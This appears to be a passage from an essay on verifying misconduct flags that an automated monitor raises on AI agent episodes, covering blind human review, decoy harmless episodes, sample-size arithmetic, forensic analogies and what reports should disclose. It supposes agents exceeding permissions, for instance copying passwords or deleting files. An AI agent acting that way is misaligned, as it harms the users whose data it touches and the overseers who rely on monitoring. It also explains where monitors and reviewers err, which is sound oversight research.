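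3. A reviewer reads the agent's instructions, permissions and actions, cites the lines that matter and locks in a verdict of "bad", "harmless" or "can't tell".
4. The software reveals the agent's reasoning. The reviewer may change the verdict, and the software keeps both versions.
5. A second reviewer goes through the same steps for every episode the first reviewer upheld and an equal number that the first reviewer dismissed, without knowing which are which.
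6. If the two disagree, a third reviewer judges the episode blind before all three discuss it. Episodes they can't agree on remain unresolved.
7. The coordinator reveals why the monitor raised each flag. If this makes a reviewer notice something new, the company can act on it, but it records the new verdict as an informed one.
8. An investigator makes the listed outside checks on the upheld episodes and on some of the decoys.

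The checks on decoys in the last step show how often a determined search finds something incriminating about a harmless episode. Without these checks, the company can't tell how much evidence an incriminating finding provides.

The reviewers also need to give their verdicts before they talk. Edmond, Towler and colleagues (2017), in *Thinking forensics*, review evidence that groups are often most accurate when they combine separate judgments, and that a first examiner's error can spread to a reviewer who knows the examiner's conclusion. Even a casual remark can spread an error this way. Gibb and Riemen give the example of an examiner who hands over a case saying "here is an easy identification".

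If reviewers confirm 90% of bad episodes and 10% of harmless ones, and one in eight new flags is correct, the first reviewer will uphold about 12 of the 50. The second reviewer then reads about 24, which makes 74 readings in all. That is about two and a half times the 30 readings needed for one person to review only the new flags. The Dutch police sometimes have up to eight examiners work on a single difficult print.

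### Why random harmless episodes measure the wrong error rate

The monitor sends reviewers the harmless episodes that look like misconduct, and those are much easier to misjudge than ordinary ones. Testing reviewers with harmless episodes picked at random from the log would be much easier, but it wouldn't show how often they misjudge the ones the monitor sends.

In the English screening data, blind second readers wanted to recall about 4% of all the women in whom screening found no cancer, but 55% of those whom the first reader had wrongly wanted to recall. If the programme had tested its second readers on randomly chosen healthy women, it would have estimated the likelihood ratio of their agreement at about 24 instead of 1.7.

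The 2023 firearms test shows the same thing with a single group of examiners. They compared four bullets with bullets from a known gun that had fired none of the four. One of the four came from an obviously different type of gun, and only 0.4% of examiners wrongly matched it. The rate for the other three was 19.2%. Error rates on this company's firearms tests are generally 1% or less, and Scurich and Albright note that such tests tend to be easy.

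If a filter discards most flags before people see them, the decoys must have passed the filter too. Otherwise the decoys will include the familiar false alarms that the filter was built to remove, and reviewers will look more accurate than they are.

The decoys should also contain the same mix of false alarms as the real queue. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 2% of harmless flags for repeated logins and 30% of harmless flags for deleted files. If three in ten of the queue's false alarms involve deleted files and the rest involve repeated logins, the overall rate is about 10%. Decoys made up only of login cases would give an estimate of 2%.

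Good decoys also make perfect blinding less important. If decoys go through the same process as real flags, reviewers' errors on them will reflect any remaining hints, such as a highlighted passage or a monitor's summary. The company could show the summary for a randomly chosen half of the decoys and hide it for the rest. The difference in false confirmations between the two halves would measure how much the summary misleads reviewers.

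### How could anyone know that a flagged episode is harmless?

Flags that earlier reviewers dismissed make poor decoys, because the test would then rely on the same judgment it is meant to check. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 50 of 500 harmless episodes and dismiss the other 450. If the company uses those 450 as decoys, it will leave out exactly the episodes that fooled people. Consistent reviewers will dismiss nearly all of the 450 again, so the company will measure a false confirmation rate close to zero when the true rate is 10%.

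Records made before the flag are a better source. If an approved request shows that the agent had permission to delete certain files, and the system logs show that it deleted nothing else, the company can be confident that a flag about the deletion was false. These cases still aren't fully representative. Work with good records may be tidier, and easier for reviewers to judge, than the work behind the average false alarm.

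The company can also create decoys by giving agents tasks in a closed test environment, where it sets the permissions and records every action. It then runs the monitor and keeps the harmless episodes that the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 1% of harmless episodes and the filter keeps 5% of those flags, one run in 2,000 produces a usable decoy, so 385 decoys would take about 770,000 runs. If the company used tasks that require suspicious-looking work and the monitor flagged 10% of them, 77,000 runs would be enough, but the false alarms might then differ from those in ordinary use.

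Another way to make a decoy is to take a doubtful episode, add a clear permission to the agent's instructions, and run the task again. If the monitor still flags the run and the agent stays within the permission, the run is harmless but closely resembles misconduct. Some decoys should keep the permission in a separate record that the transcript doesn't mention. Reviewers can't be expected to judge those correctly, but real queues contain such cases, and leaving them out would make confirmations seem more reliable than they are.

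No one can be certain that a decoy is harmless, because an agent can do harm that no record shows. If 2% of the decoys are actually bad and reviewers confirm 90% of those, a false confirmation rate of 10% will be measured as 11.6%, which hardly matters. But a rate of 1% will be measured as 2.8%, so a company that wants to prove a very low rate must ensure that very few of its decoys are bad.

Decoys must also be convincing. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work in six forensic disciplines, according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes an examiner who recognised one mock case because the gun smelled too old. Examiners get a gift card for spotting a mock case and pay the director a dollar if they wrongly suspect a real one.

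Three of the 11 firearms examiners identified some of the mock cases, and a 2025 analysis found that examiners gave more inconclusive answers on the cases they identified. Critics dispute that finding, and the journal is investigating concerns about the paper. Still, a company should ask reviewers which episodes they think are decoys and compare their error rates on the decoys they recognised with their error rates on the rest of the decoys.

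### How many decoys are enough?

If reviewers wrongly confirm a share f of decoys, the number needed to estimate f to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

number of decoys = 1.96² × f × (1 − f) / m²

For a rate of 10% and a margin of three percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.0009, or about 385 verdicts. At ten decoys a week, collecting them would take about nine months.

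To see what this precision is worth, suppose reviewers uphold 115 of the 572 flagged episodes in the running example. Artificial bad episodes have shown that they confirm 90% of bad ones. The number of bad episodes among the 572 is then:

(episodes upheld − f × episodes reviewed) / (0.9 − f)

With f at 10%, this is (115 − 57.2) / 0.8, or about 72. Reviewers will have upheld about 65 of those bad episodes, so the other 50 or so of the 115 upheld episodes are harmless. The table shows how the estimate changes with the number of decoys, ignoring chance variation in the other figures.

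| Decoys judged | Plausible false confirmation rate | Bad episodes among the 115 upheld | Time at ten a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 5% to 15% | 35 to 91 | 14 weeks |
| 385 | 7% to 13% | 48 to 81 | 39 weeks |
| 865 | 8% to 12% | 53 to 76 | 87 weeks |

Even with 385 decoys, the company can't be sure that most of the upheld episodes are bad. With about 30, it would know very little. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) had the same problem in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* when they used automated detectors to look for users who abused chatbots. In one group of 223 messages, 18 were abusive, which puts the true share between 5.2% and 12.4%. In a sample of 29 messages that the detectors hadn't flagged, 4 were abusive, which puts the true share between 5.5% and 30.6%.

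A perfect score on a small test also proves little. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (2018) reports that Dutch examiners reached 53 conclusions in mock cases, none of them misleading. But only 22 of those concerned cartridge cases from different guns, so the false match rate could have been as high as 13%.

Near-copies add less information than independent cases, so the formula gives too small a margin of error when the sample contains them. Zeng and colleagues found that 37% of flagged messages exactly repeated an earlier one. If 385 decoys are five versions each of 77 situations, and reviewers treat all five versions alike, the margin is nearly seven percentage points instead of three.

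### Context, delay and emergencies

Sequential unmasking controls when an examiner receives relevant context and isn't meant to withhold it, according to Otgaar and colleagues. This addresses reviewers who may worry that they can't judge an episode without context. For fingerprints, Gibb and Riemen say an examiner needs to know what kind of surface a print came from but not whether the suspect has a criminal record. Similarly, a reviewer of transcripts needs the agent's task and permissions from the start, but not the monitor's severity score.

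A reviewer with no guidance may never find the important command in a very long transcript. The software could highlight the actions that led to the flag without explaining what seemed wrong with them. This makes the review somewhat less independent, but the company can measure the effect by highlighting the same kinds of actions in decoys.

Blind review takes extra work, which is a fair objection, but software can do much of it. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes a time when Dutch screening staff considered full blinding "too complex" but expected digital mammography to solve this by hiding and recording each reader's score automatically. AI transcripts are already digital, so hiding a label takes almost no work. The software should also stop reviewers from looking at the label before they record their own judgment. Second readers in the United Kingdom can look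 at the first reader's decision early, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

A company can reserve the full procedure for episodes that it plans to publish or that could have serious consequences, plus a random sample of the rest. The Dutch police similarly ask whether a case needs three more examiners before bringing them in to settle a disagreement. Often it doesn't, because other fingerprints have already identified the same person.

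Some flags are too urgent for these steps. If an agent seems to be copying passwords, a reviewer should see everything the monitor has found and decide within minutes whether to stop it. That decision doesn't require strong evidence. Even if only one flag in eight is correct, pausing eight agents to stop one bad one may be well worth it if pauses cause little disruption. The company can save the transcript and logs as they were at that moment and have someone judge the episode blind later. It should report the later verdict as the confirmation and the first as its reason for acting.

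Potential reviewers may already have heard about the incident. The Dutch police don't let examiners work on cases from their own region, and a company could similarly use reviewers from another team or from outside the company. For an incident as widely known as the attack on Hugging Face, the company may not find anyone who could judge the transcripts blind. It would then have to rely on evidence other than the transcripts.

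### What a report of confirmed cases should disclose

Readers of a company's report can judge its confirmed cases only if they know how it found and checked them. The report should include:

- the number of episodes at each stage, from those monitored to those flagged, kept by the filter, reviewed and upheld, with deliberate tests counted separately;
- the definition of a bad episode, and whether the company wrote it before the review;
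- what reviewers knew about the flag before they gave their first verdict, and how many changed it after learning more;
- how often two reviewers disagreed, who settled the disagreement, and how many episodes ended as "can't tell";
- how many decoys reviewers judged and how many they wrongly confirmed, where the decoys came from, how the company knew they were harmless, and how many the reviewers recognised;
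- how many artificial bad episodes reviewers judged, and how many of those they confirmed;
- which upheld episodes have outside support, and which outside checks found nothing.

What reviewers know beforehand can change what their result means. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* discusses a study of whether police officers could tell what drugs people had taken. The officers had been told that their subjects would have taken drugs, and which types were possible. This ruled out many wrong answers, so the study's accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well officers do without that information.

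Inconclusive answers can hide just as much, because examiners can avoid wrong answers by declining to give one. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 570 determinations from 51 of Houston's mock cases, with no unsatisfactory results. But examiners called the evidence inconclusive in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. Some of the evidence was of poor quality, so many of those answers may have been reasonable, but readers still need the number.

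The audit by Zeng and colleagues is a good example of such disclosure. They report the share of correct flags for each category, from 1.3% to 82.4%, instead of only an average. An AI model made most of these judgments, and one of the researchers rechecked 107 items without seeing the model's answers. They also say that the recheck covered only one of the eight abuse categories and that they didn't choose the items at random.

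A company that has never tested its reviewers on decoys can still publish their findings, but it should write "Reviewers who had read the monitor's summary upheld 115 of 572 flags" rather than "We confirmed 115 cases of misconduct", which claims more than the company knows.
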